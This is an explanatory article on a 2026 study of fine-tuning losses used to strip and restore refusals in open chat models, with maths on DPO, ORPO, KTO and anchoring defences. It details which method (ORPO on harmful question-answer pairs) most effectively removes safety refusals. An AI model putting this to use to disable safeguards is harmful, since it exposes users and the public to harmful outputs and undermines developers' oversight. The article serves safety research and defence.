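# Why the same loss function can be better at breaking a model's refusals than at restoring them

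## What the 2026 comparison of breaking and restoring found

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can weaken or restore this behaviour. All fine-tuning works by reducing a loss function, a formula that measures how poorly the model fits the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the simplest loss and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a given answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred, and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also uses pairs, but it adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

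In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used these losses both to break models and to restore them. They first broke models that refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them to answer, then tried to restore their refusals. ORPO was the strongest method for breaking models and DPO the strongest for restoring them. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in April and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue.

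The best-supported finding is that ORPO broke all four models far better than DPO did. ORPO's lead over plain SFT comes from a single model, and DPO's lead at restoring refusals depends a good deal on how the model was broken and which data was used to repair it.

### Models, methods and test

The four models were the chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 (9 billion) and Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 (9 billion). All are open models, so anyone can download and retrain them.

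The list of six fine-tuning methods mixes losses with something else. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 all use the SFT loss. They differ in which numbers inside the model the training may change. Each freezes the model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. LoRA adds to a weight matrix W a correction made of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input h computes

Wh + (α/r) · W_u W_d h

in place of Wh, where the rank r sets how thin the two matrices are and α scales the correction. QLoRA does the same on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. AdaLoRA gives more rank to the matrices that matter more, and IA3 only rescales some internal activations. DPO and ORPO really are different losses, and Zhang and colleagues trained both through LoRA adapters of the same rank as in the SFT runs. So the comparison of losses proper is LoRA against DPO against ORPO, and even that is not perfectly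 clean, because the SFT runs had a learning rate six to seven times higher.

The authors did not test Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. They also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, citing its cost.

The training set for breaking refusals had 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. SFT used only the complying answer, while DPO and ORPO used both and treated the complying answer as the preferred one. The training set for restoring refusals combined 950 pairs from safe-rlhf and 500 from hh-rlhf, two public preference datasets. The preferred answer in each of these pairs is the less harmful of the two, but not necessarily a refusal.

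The test used 1,900 other harmful questions from four public benchmarks (XSTest, AdvBench, SafeBench and Do-Not-Answer). Three judge models, Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. (The appendix gives the threshold for an unsafe label as "more than two" judges, which taken literally would mean all three.) The unsafety score is the share of questions that drew an unsafe answer, so it should be high after breaking a model's refusals and low after restoring them.

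To check the judges, the authors labelled 200 answers by hand, and the judges agreed with them on 84%. Half of the answers came from an original model and half from a broken one, so the check did not cover restored models, where DPO did something odd, as described below.

Zhang and colleagues also measured general ability by average accuracy (0 to 100) on four standard tests of knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and physical common sense.

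### Breaking

The scores below are Zhang and colleagues' results after breaking. As a follow-up, they added full-parameter SFT, which updates every weight in the model without using an adapter.

| Model | Before | IA3 | DPO | AdaLoRA | QLoRA | LoRA | Full SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.351 | 0.520 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.682 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.758 |
| Mistral | 0.531 | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.726 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
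| GLM-4 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.427 | 0.493 | 0.639 | 0.754 | 0.801 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.226 | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.513 | 0.796 |
| Average | 0.288 | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.547 | 0.590 | 0.711 | 0.754 |

ORPO beat DPO on every model, by margins ranging from 0.18 on Mistral to 0.57 on Gemma 2. Both losses used the same pairs and adapters of the same size, so this is the most reliable result in the paper. The paper is a little inconsistent about how badly DPO did. It puts DPO in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, at 0.48 to 0.59, but elsewhere calls it largely ineffective. DPO's average of 0.416, against 0.288 for the untouched models, fits the second description better.

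DPO's scores also stayed low at every training set size tested. As the set grew, LoRA's scores rose earliest, while ORPO's rose more gradually but reached a higher level.

ORPO's advantage over SFT is much less reliable. The paper's ranking of ORPO as the best breaking method overall depends on Gemma 2. Without that model, the averages over the remaining three are 0.741 for ORPO, 0.757 for LoRA and 0.777 for full SFT. ORPO does not have the top score on any of those three, though on Llama 3.1 it trails AdaLoRA by only three questions out of 1,900, a negligible difference.

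Gemma 2 began with an unsafety score of 0.022, and SFT through adapters raised it to at most 0.110. DPO reached 0.226, and ORPO reached 0.796, its highest score on any model. Full SFT reached only 0.513, although it changed all of the weights and ORPO changed less than 1 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss matters here and that the number of trainable weights does not explain the result. They attribute ORPO's score to its loss, which trains the model to imitate the harmful answer and also makes the refusal less likely.

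There is also a decent argument for giving the Gemma 2 results extra weight, because it was the only one of the four models with strong refusals to begin with. Mistral, for example, answered more than half of the harmful questions before it was modified. On the three models other than Gemma 2, most of the effective methods scored between 0.68 and 0.80, which may reflect a ceiling. If so, only the Gemma 2 results can distinguish a good breaking method from a very good one.

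The paper's analysis by type of question gives the ceiling some support. The original models had very different weak spots, but these differences mostly vanished after effective breaking. The models then readily answered questions about fraud, malware and illegal activity, and gave unsafe answers about law or health much less often. Since neither the model nor the method changed this profile much, the paper attributes it to the training data. It also proposes that categories break most easily when their training answers resemble one another. This is doubtful as a general rule, because illegal activity and health consultation have nearly the same internal similarity (0.660 and 0.651), yet the paper lists illegal activity among the most vulnerable categories and health consultation among the most robust.

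A second breaking dataset, which is public and has only 100 questions, produced the same ordering with lower scores. ORPO averaged 0.61 over the four models, LoRA 0.48 and QLoRA 0.47. ORPO was again the only one of the six methods to break Gemma 2's refusals, raising its score from 0.02 to 0.54. The Gemma 2 result therefore held on both datasets, but it is harder to judge whether it would hold in a second training run with a different random seed, because the paper gives one score per combination and no spread across repeated runs.

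Breaking the models' refusals did little harm to their general ability. The four original models averaged 74.7. After breaking, the average was 73.6 with ORPO, 75.7 with DPO, 68.5 with LoRA and 69.9 with QLoRA. The paper attributes most of the drop with LoRA and QLoRA to Llama 3.1, which became worse at following instructions. After LoRA, about 22 percent of its answers on the reading test were in the wrong format and were counted as errors.

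In an earlier comparison, *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) ranked SFT as the strongest breaking method, but they did not test a preference loss.

### Restoring

To test how well refusals could be restored, Zhang and colleagues kept only Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They applied all six methods to each model's six broken versions, once with each preference dataset. They report the outcomes as changes in the unsafety score. The next table adds each change to the broken model's starting score to give its final score, which is more informative. It covers safe-rlhf, the dataset that worked better, and the three methods that allow a comparison of losses. The original Llama 3.1 scored 0.35 and the original Gemma 2 scored 0.02.

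| Method used for breaking | Llama 3.1, broken | After LoRA | After DPO | After ORPO | Gemma 2, broken | After LoRA | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| QLoRA | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| IA3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
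| DPO | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On Llama 3.1, DPO removed nearly every unsafe answer in four of the six versions, but none in the two that LoRA and QLoRA had broken. The paper reports this exception without explaining it. It is strange because DPO worked on the version broken by AdaLoRA, which uses the same loss and data as LoRA and had done slightly more damage to the model's refusals.

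LoRA and QLoRA lowered Llama 3.1's general ability from 76.4 to 67.7 and 68.8, respectively, while every other method left it at 76 or above. The drop may mean that these two methods moved the model further from its original state, in ways the unsafety score does not measure, and that DPO could no longer restore it. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested.

The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 35 percent of the test questions, so the versions that scored zero after DPO gave fewer unsafe answers than the model did before it was broken. A defender may want that, but a model that refused everything or replied with harmless nonsense would also score zero, and neither the hand-labelled sample nor the ability tests were designed to catch indiscriminate refusal. The ability scores do rule out total collapse, since the version that ORPO had broken and DPO restored still averaged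 about 68.

ORPO, by contrast, always ended at a score between 0.37 and 0.44, from twelve starting points between 0.02 and 0.80 on two different models. For Llama 3.1 this is close to the original level, so ORPO did better than DPO there if restoring means returning to the original. But five of the six Gemma 2 versions had been broken only partly or hardly at all, and ORPO made all five less safe while training on data meant to make them safer. The version that IA3 had failed to break went from 0.02 to 0.42.

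The narrow range of final scores suggests that ORPO taught both models to answer like the preferred answers in safe-rlhf, whatever their scores were before. If some of those answers comply in a milder form, a model that imitates them will comply too. LoRA, which also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, ended between 0.41 and 0.46 on Llama 3.1. It also raised the scores of the five mostly intact versions of Gemma 2, though by less than ORPO did.

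DPO was the safer choice in this respect. When it did the restoring, the unsafety score rose in two of the 24 combinations across both models and both datasets, by at most 0.03. With ORPO the score rose in 15 of 24. DPO also ended with a lower score than ORPO in 20 of the 24, but ten of those were versions of Gemma 2 that had never scored above 0.23, so doing better there meant little more than not making the model less safe. DPO had the lower score in ten of the other 14 combinations.

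A model broken by ORPO is the most important case for the supposed asymmetry because it combines the strongest attack with the strongest repair. In this case, the choice of data reverses the ranking of the restoring methods. The figures are changes in the unsafety score, so the most negative number in a row marks the best restoring method.

| Model broken by ORPO | Data for restoring | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
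|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | safe-rlhf | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | hh-rlhf | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 | safe-rlhf | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.36 |
| Gemma 2 | hh-rlhf | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.33 |

DPO did best by a wide margin in the first row and by 0.03 in the third. With hh-rlhf, LoRA did best on Llama 3.1 and ORPO on Gemma 2. Zhang and colleagues write that DPO restored Llama 3.1 best with hh-rlhf too, except after LoRA or QLoRA, but this contradicts their own figures for the version that ORPO had broken. No method brought Gemma 2 near its original 0.02, and its lowest score in these two rows is about 0.41.

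The abstract adds that DPO restores safety "at the expense of model utility", which is true for Llama 3.1 with safe-rlhf. Averaged over the six broken versions, DPO reduced general ability by 7.9 points, ORPO by 5.5 and LoRA by 2.5. The worst tradeoff was on the version that LoRA had broken, where DPO reduced general ability by 11.9 points and restored no safety. With hh-rlhf, however, LoRA caused a larger average loss than DPO, 14.3 points compared with 5.9. On Gemma 2, DPO reduced general ability by about one point with either dataset.

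### Five rounds, and the same data in reverse

Many people can modify an open model in turn, so Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when breaking and restoring alternate. They ran five rounds on Llama 3.1, using ORPO both to break the model's refusals with the 390 harmful questions and to restore them with safe-rlhf.

Breaking and restoring both became slightly less effective with each round. The unsafety score after breaking gradually fell, while the score after restoring gradually rose. General ability also declined modestly. The paper plots these trends but does not give the individual scores. Its authors suspect that both series would eventually stabilize.

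With hh-rlhf as the repair data, the score settled at a bad level. The first restoring step lowered it only from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds, neither breaking nor restoring changed it much, and Llama 3.1 stayed at about 0.77.

Part of the reason may lie in the way the steps stack up. After each one, the authors merged the trained adapter into the model and began the next step from the result. One full round therefore gives

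new model = old model + breaking adapter + restoring adapter.

The restoring step trains a further correction on top of the breaking adapter, which stays in place. The correction only has to lower the loss on its training examples, not cancel the adapter's effect. It can do this in many ways that leave traces of the earlier change elsewhere in the model.

A variant of the experiment is more relevant to the question of losses. The authors restored the model with the same dataset they had used to break it, but swapped the labels so that the refusal became the preferred answer and the harmful answer the dispreferred one. This dataset worked best of the three used for restoring in the multi-round experiment. Even so, restoring did not exactly reverse the breaking. Over the rounds, the scores after breaking fell and the scores after restoring rose, as they had with safe-rlhf, until both levelled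 off.

The swap is the paper's closest thing to a controlled test of direction, because it keeps the model, loss, questions and answers the same and switches only the labels. ORPO restored refusals well in this test, which counts against any theory that its loss is inherently bad at restoring them. Its poor results with the public datasets may have more to do with their preferred answers, which were not plain refusals. But the swap was run only with ORPO, so it is unclear whether DPO would keep its lead when the answer to imitate is a plain refusal.

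## How the reference model limits DPO

DPO's reference model is a natural explanation for its weak results at breaking refusals. Zhang and colleagues used each model's own initial state as the reference, because staying close to it helps preserve general ability. When the goal is to break refusals, DPO therefore measures progress relative to a model that heavily favours refusal. ORPO has no reference model, so its loss is not tied to that starting point.

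The mathematics behind this explanation comes from work on ordinary preference training and is sound. DPO's training signal from a pair of answers can fade long before the model's behaviour changes. But restoring refusals uses the same loss, with the broken model as the reference, so an unsuitable reference should hinder restoring too.

### How the learning signal fades

The margin of a pair is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. The reference margin is the same quantity under the reference model. For each pair, the DPO loss is

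−log σ(β(margin − reference margin)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1, that controls how quickly the loss responds.

Training adjusts the model along the gradient of this loss. The slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−β(margin − reference margin)) × gradient of the margin.

The last factor is the direction that widens the margin, and the σ factor sets how strongly each pair moves the model in that direction. The model and its reference are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight then falls towards zero as the margin rises above its starting value, however low that value was.

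*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem premature satisfaction. In its example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the model's margin to −1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but its margin is now 2 above the reference margin, so the weight has fallen to 0.119. A loss that used only the model's margin would still have a weight of 0.73.

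Refusal looks like a severe case. Suppose the original model gives a refusal 40 nats more log-probability than the harmful answer (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so 40 nats is a factor of about 10^17). With β at 0.1, the weight is down to 0.12 when training has closed half the gap, though the refusal is still almost 500 million times as likely as the harmful answer. When the two answers are equally likely, the weight is 0.018. Without a reference, the weight would be 0.88 at the halfway point and 0.5 at the end. On this account, DPO fails to break refusals because the weight loses most of its value before the harmful answer becomes as likely as the refusal.

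How much this matters depends on β. Yuan and colleagues' example uses a β at least ten times as large as the values they trained with, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the weight of their example pair would fall only to 0.45. Premature satisfaction is serious only when β times the reference model's error is well above 1. Refusals may well meet that condition, since developers train models specifically to make them likely, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the reference margins of their training pairs.

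AdamW, the optimizer in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size. If only some pairs' gradients shrink, those pairs lose influence, but if all of them shrink together, the optimizer partly compensates. The 390 pairs used to break refusals all set a complying answer against a refusal, so their gradients may well shrink together, in which case the weights alone would overstate the slowdown.

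*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) goes further in criticising the reference, arguing that one that ranks a pair wrongly shifts the loss towards its flat region and so shrinks the gradient. This is true when comparing different references for the same trained model, but not at the start of the usual procedure, where the model and its reference are the same and all pairs have the same weight. DPO lets the log-probability margin between the two responses grow by a similar amount for each pair, roughly 40 nats at a β of 0.1, before the gradient nearly vanishes. The reference matters when changing the behaviour requires a larger shift than this range comfortably allows.

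### Clipping the reference

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term of the loss. Where the reference margin is negative, HyPO replaces it with zero:

−log σ(β(margin − max{0, reference margin})).

The loss still compares the model with the reference on pairs that the reference already ranks correctly. For the rest, the weight depends only on the model's own margin and stays above 0.5 until the model ranks the pair correctly. Yuan and colleagues preferred this to dropping the reference, because the reference also keeps training stable. They found that choosing a better reference is not enough by itself. Even with a reference that had already been through preference training, about 45 percent of the pairs in their dataset had a negative reference margin.

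The two losses were compared by training Llama 3 8B with identical settings on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs on general instructions. The model trained with HyPO gave the preferred answer more probability in 60.4 percent of evaluation pairs, against 55.9 percent with DPO. A judge model comparing the two models' own answers chose HyPO's 55.9 percent of the time (the match with DPO's figure is a coincidence).

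The paper's headline result is larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks. But that version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference model and requires the margin to exceed its target by a fixed amount. In a test on Llama 3 that removed these additions, the full version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points and the version with clipping alone beat it by 4.7. Clipping therefore accounts for about half of the gain, which is still good evidence that premature satisfaction hurts DPO's performance in ordinary use.

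None of these experiments concerned refusals, but Yuan and colleagues mention a relevant limitation. HyPO can amplify the error when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favors the other answer. From a developer's point of view, every pair in a dataset for breaking refusals fits this description, because the label marks the harmful answer as better while the original model gives the other answer a higher probability. The drag that HyPO removes is a modest safeguard in that setting.

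### What it takes to flip a ranking

Two years earlier, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had worked out how low the DPO loss must go before the model ranks a pair correctly. Suppose the reference favours the wrong answer by c nats, so that the reference margin is −c. The loss for the pair is then

−log σ(β(margin + c)).

The DPO loss falls steadily as the margin rises, and the model ranks the pair correctly once the margin reaches zero. The loss at zero margin is −log σ(βc), so the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at or below that value.

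The table works this out for a β of 0.1. The loss always starts at −log σ(0), or 0.693.

| Reference's error c (nats) | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

To correct a ranking error of 5 nats, training must cut the loss on that pair by about a third. To correct an error of 40 nats, it must cut the loss by 97 percent. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that rankings have changed. Much of the fall can come from pairs that the model ranked correctly before training and now separates more widely.

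Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO for five epochs. In the Pythia run, which they describe in detail, the training loss fell throughout, but when the held-out loss was lowest, fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped. Ranking improved substantially only well after the model had begun to overfit. Finished chat models did no better. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 40 percent of the pairs in one dataset correctly, while perfect optimization would have reached about 99 percent at a typical β.

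This is striking evidence that the reference matters, but it fits the breaking results less well than it seems to. The training data was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the source of the hh-rlhf sample that Zhang and colleagues used for restoring. If rankings are slow to flip on that data, the effect should show up in the restoring experiments. It may have, since restoring worked less well with hh-rlhf than with safe-rlhf, but Zhang and colleagues attribute that to hh-rlhf being smaller and covering less.

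The condition also describes a threshold without proving that training cannot reach it. Chen and colleagues show that a perfectly optimized DPO model would have

margin = reference margin + (1/β) × log(α/(1 − α)),

where α is the proportion of people who favour the preferred answer. If 90 percent do and β is 0.1, the second term is about 22 nats, so even perfect training could not overturn an error of 40. If everyone agrees, the term is infinite and no error is too large. The dataset for breaking always marks the complying answer as preferred, so there the reference can slow DPO down but cannot set a limit on where it ends up. The public datasets for restoring record human judgments, on which people do disagree. By this argument, the anchor should be more of an obstacle in restoring than in breaking.

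### Whether the starting margins differ

The reference model can explain the asymmetry only if it limits DPO more when the aim is to break refusals than when it is to restore them. In both cases, DPO's push towards the preferred answer weakens as the margin grows. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) criticises DPO for this when the aim is safety. The starting margin could differ between the two cases, however, and length is one possible reason.

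A model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over tokens, and each token lowers it, so long answers have low probability almost regardless of content. The following example uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect, and its reasoning is not based on an experiment. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful answer has 300, and each token lowers the log-probability by half a nat. Whichever kind of answer the model has learned to avoid gets a further penalty of 15 nats, which falls on the first few words, where the model starts to either refuse or comply.

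| Reference model | Log-probability of refusal | Log-probability of harmful answer | Reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for breaking | −10 | −165 | −155 |
| Broken model, for restoring | −25 | −150 | +125 |

The broken model in this example would comply practically every time, yet it gives the refusal far more probability than the harmful answer. This is because a model can comply in an enormous number of ways, so each particular 300-token text gets a tiny share of the total probability. By Chen and colleagues' condition, breaking would require a loss below about 0.0000002 for the model to rank the harmful answer above the refusal. In restoring, the refusal already ranks higher before training starts.

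Length effects of this kind appear in real data. Chen and colleagues found that their chat models' ranking accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points higher when calculated from average log-probabilities per token than from raw log-probabilities. They also found that the pairs DPO has the most trouble learning are substantially longer than the easy ones.

Length makes the ranking test uneven between the two directions, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, at least not through the reference. DPO's weight depends on the margin minus the reference margin, and the 140 nats that come from length are in both, so they cancel. The opening of the answer has to change. In the example, that takes a shift of 15 nats in either direction, and the weight at that point would be 0.18 both ways.

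The length of the answers creates another weakness. Raising the log-probability of each token in a 300-token harmful answer by a tenth of a nat adds 30 nats to the margin, enough to bring the weight below 0.05, and this can happen without changing how the model begins its answer. But training to restore refusals can take the same shortcut, by slightly lowering the probability of each token and leaving the opening unchanged. The shortcut may help to explain why DPO works less well than hoped, but again not why this happens mainly in one direction.

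A version of the anchoring explanation still holds if the original model's initial preference is stronger than the broken model's. This is quite plausible, because developers put far more safety training into a chat model than 390 questions can deeply undo. If the original favours refusing by 30 nats and the broken version favours complying by only 5, the weight at the point where behaviour flips would be 0.05 in breaking and 0.38 in restoring. The anchor would then hinder breaking much more than restoring.

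If this version is right, DPO should have the least effect on the model that refuses most firmly. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, DPO raised the unsafety score most on Gemma 2, the strongest refuser of the four models. Gemma 2's score had more room to rise, but adjusting for that changes little. DPO turned 21 percent of Gemma 2's safe answers into unsafe ones, compared with 24 percent for GLM-4, 14 percent for Mistral and 10 percent for Llama 3.1. On Gemma 2, DPO also did better than any of the adapter methods with the SFT loss, even though that loss has no reference model to limit its effect.

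This counts against anchoring as the main explanation but does not rule it out. The unsafety score measures how many questions a model refuses, while the anchor depends on how strongly the model favours refusal on the training pairs. Llama 3.1 may refuse fewer questions than Gemma 2 but give refusal just as high a probability on the ones it does refuse.

The training data may matter more than either model. In the pairs used for breaking, a chat model will strongly favour the refusal. In the safe-rlhf pairs, both answers may engage with the question, so even a thoroughly broken model might not favour the worse one by much. The starting margins could then differ a great deal between breaking and restoring because of the pairs, and choosing different data would change that difference.

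All of this could be checked by computing the reference margins, which takes one pass of each model over the training pairs and no training. The margins could also help explain why DPO oddly failed to restore the two Llama 3.1 versions that LoRA and QLoRA had broken. If those versions favour harmful answers by a much wider margin than the version broken with AdaLoRA, anchoring would be a good explanation, but if the margins are similar, the failure has another cause.

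### What the same reasoning predicts for KTO

KTO also uses a reference model, so it offers another way to test the explanation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built its loss on the log-probability of each single answer under the model minus that under the reference, here called r. The loss compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. Leaving aside constant factors, the loss is

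1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer, and
1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one.

Differentiating KTO's loss gives a weight of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is the quantity inside σ. This weight peaks at 0.25 when u is zero and approaches zero as u moves far in either direction. DPO's weight approaches zero only as a pair moves in the right direction. Suppose β is 0.1 and training on other examples has moved a pair 40 nats in the wrong direction. DPO would give the pair a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum. KTO would give an answer that had moved as far a weight of 0.018, so the answer would have almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against mislabelled data, at the risk of ignoring hard but necessary examples.

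At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so every answer is at the peak of the curve, whether training is breaking refusals or restoring them. The saturating curve therefore predicts no asymmetry between the two. It suggests KTO should fade about as early as DPO and be about as weak at breaking refusals, or somewhat weaker if many answers drift the wrong way.

The reference point, z₀, might behave differently when training restores refusals than when it breaks them. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by pairing questions in a small batch with the answers to other questions, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing any negative result with zero. Refusals are nearly interchangeable, so one written for a question about fraud will usually work for a question about malware. As restoring makes refusals more likely in general, r rises almost as much for mismatched refusals as for matched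 ones, and z₀ rises with it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that such a blunt increase makes no progress, and it does not lower the loss. But training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, and the gradient's weight is greatest when r equals z₀, so the push towards refusal should persist. A harmful answer is specific to its question, so when training breaks refusals, r should rise above z₀ and the push should fade sooner. That would make KTO, like DPO, better at restoring refusals than at breaking them.

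This prediction could easily fail because the batches also contain undesirable answers, whose probability falls during training. If these answers pull the average down to zero, z₀ stays at zero and the difference between the directions disappears.

No published study appears to have used KTO both to break a model's refusals and to restore them. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) provides the closest evidence, but it covers only training towards safety. It compares KTO and DPO on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. KTO made the model safer, but it benefited considerably from a round of SFT first, and the model's divergence from its reference jumped during training. A push that doesn't fade could cause such a jump, although instability has many other possible causes.

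The same paper suggests a simpler reason why DPO does well at restoring refusals. When the preferred answers are refusals, producing more refusals always improves the loss. No stock answer complies with every request, so training to break refusals can't improve the loss in the same way. This may explain the asymmetry better than anchoring does, but it applies only where the preferred answers are refusals, and many in safe-rlhf may not be.

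### Using the original safe model as the anchor

If a reference holds a model near its starting behaviour, a developer can choose a safe one on purpose. Constrained SFT, an earlier defence that An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, analyse and build on, does this token by token. It multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for each token by

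2σ(−βₜ r),

where r now compares the token's probability under the model with its probability under the original aligned model, and βₜ depends on the token's position. At the start the factor is 1, which is plain SFT. As the token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, the factor falls. This is premature satisfaction put to good use. The developers of the method set βₜ high for the first few tokens, where a model commits itself to refusing or complying, so learning fades fastest there.

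An and colleagues found that this method depends too much on harmful content appearing where the method was designed to handle it. Their own method, Dual-Reference SFT, adds a second reference model whose refusals have been deliberately removed. The two references give similar probabilities to harmless tokens, but the second gives much higher probabilities to harmful ones. Where the probabilities are similar, training proceeds almost exactly as in SFT. Where the safe reference gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.5, the formula reduces the gradient to roughly 0.4 percent of its ordinary size. An and colleagues report that models trained this way kept their refusals when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples and earlier defences failed. The defence suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but it doesn't protect an open model from people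 who download it and choose their own loss.

A looser form of anchoring adds a penalty for diverging from the reference model to an ordinary loss. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared this with five other objectives, including SFT, DPO and ORPO, by training models on harmless tasks and then trying to bypass their refusals with jailbreak prompts. It reports that models became more vulnerable with more SFT or DPO training, that the penalty slowed this increase, and that ORPO kept vulnerability lowest. Only the penalty and ORPO caused no significant drift on tests of manipulative and callous personality traits.

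Their averages are less favourable to the penalty. On school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5 percent of the time with the penalty, the highest rate of the six methods, compared with 8.5 percent with SFT and 6.8 percent with ORPO. On the other three tasks, the methods differed by less than two points. The DPO result is also hard to use as evidence about anchoring, because the paper's DPO formula omits the reference model. If the code also omitted it, DPO had no anchor in this study.

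The obvious experiment for restoring refusals is to give DPO the original safe model as its reference instead of the broken one, so that the anchor pulls toward the repair. In the invented example above, the refusal leads by 125 nats in the broken model and by 155 in the original. The margin would therefore start 30 nats below the reference margin, and with β at 0.1 the weight would start at 0.95 instead of 0.5. It would fall to 0.5 only when the model favoured refusal as strongly as the original did.

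Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried something related in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They trained a model towards a blend of its own outputs and those of an already aligned model. Their method cut the length of a small reasoning model's output by 55 percent without hurting its performance, but that result is about brevity and isn't evidence about refusals. Zhang and colleagues did not try the original model as a reference. A defender who has the original model could simply use it instead of the broken one, so using it as a reference would mainly help those who want to keep something useful that the broken model has learned since.

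## Likelihood displacement and where the lost probability goes

The anchoring explanation covers how quickly the margin grows, but not whether each answer becomes more or less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a preferred answer from −20 to −35 and that of the dispreferred answer from −25 to −60. The margin grows from 5 to 25 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the model is now about 3 million times less likely to give the preferred answer.

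Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls over a training run that reduces the loss. Probabilities sum to one, so other answers must gain what the pair loses. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

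Displacement is most severe when the two answers in a pair are alike, which is more likely in the data for restoring refusals than in the data for breaking them. This suggests that DPO should be worse at restoring refusals, which contradicts the result of the 2026 comparison. But the displaced probability can also go to refusals, in which case displacement would help restore them.

### Why the loss permits it

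One early account compared DPO's push on the two answers. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, wrote x₁ for the preferred answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio for the dispreferred answer. The DPO loss is then

−log(x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)),

and the size of its slope in x₁, divided by the size of its slope in x₂, is x₂/x₁. Both ratios start at 1. If training has raised x₁ to 2 and lowered x₂ to 0.1, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the dispreferred answer as to the preferred one. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than it teaches the model to give good ones. They also argue that the result depends heavily on the probabilities at the start, which would explain why DPO does poorly after weak SFT. *Stable Preference Optimization*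 (2025) takes up this dependence and proposes a bilevel method, with one optimization problem nested inside another, to counter it.

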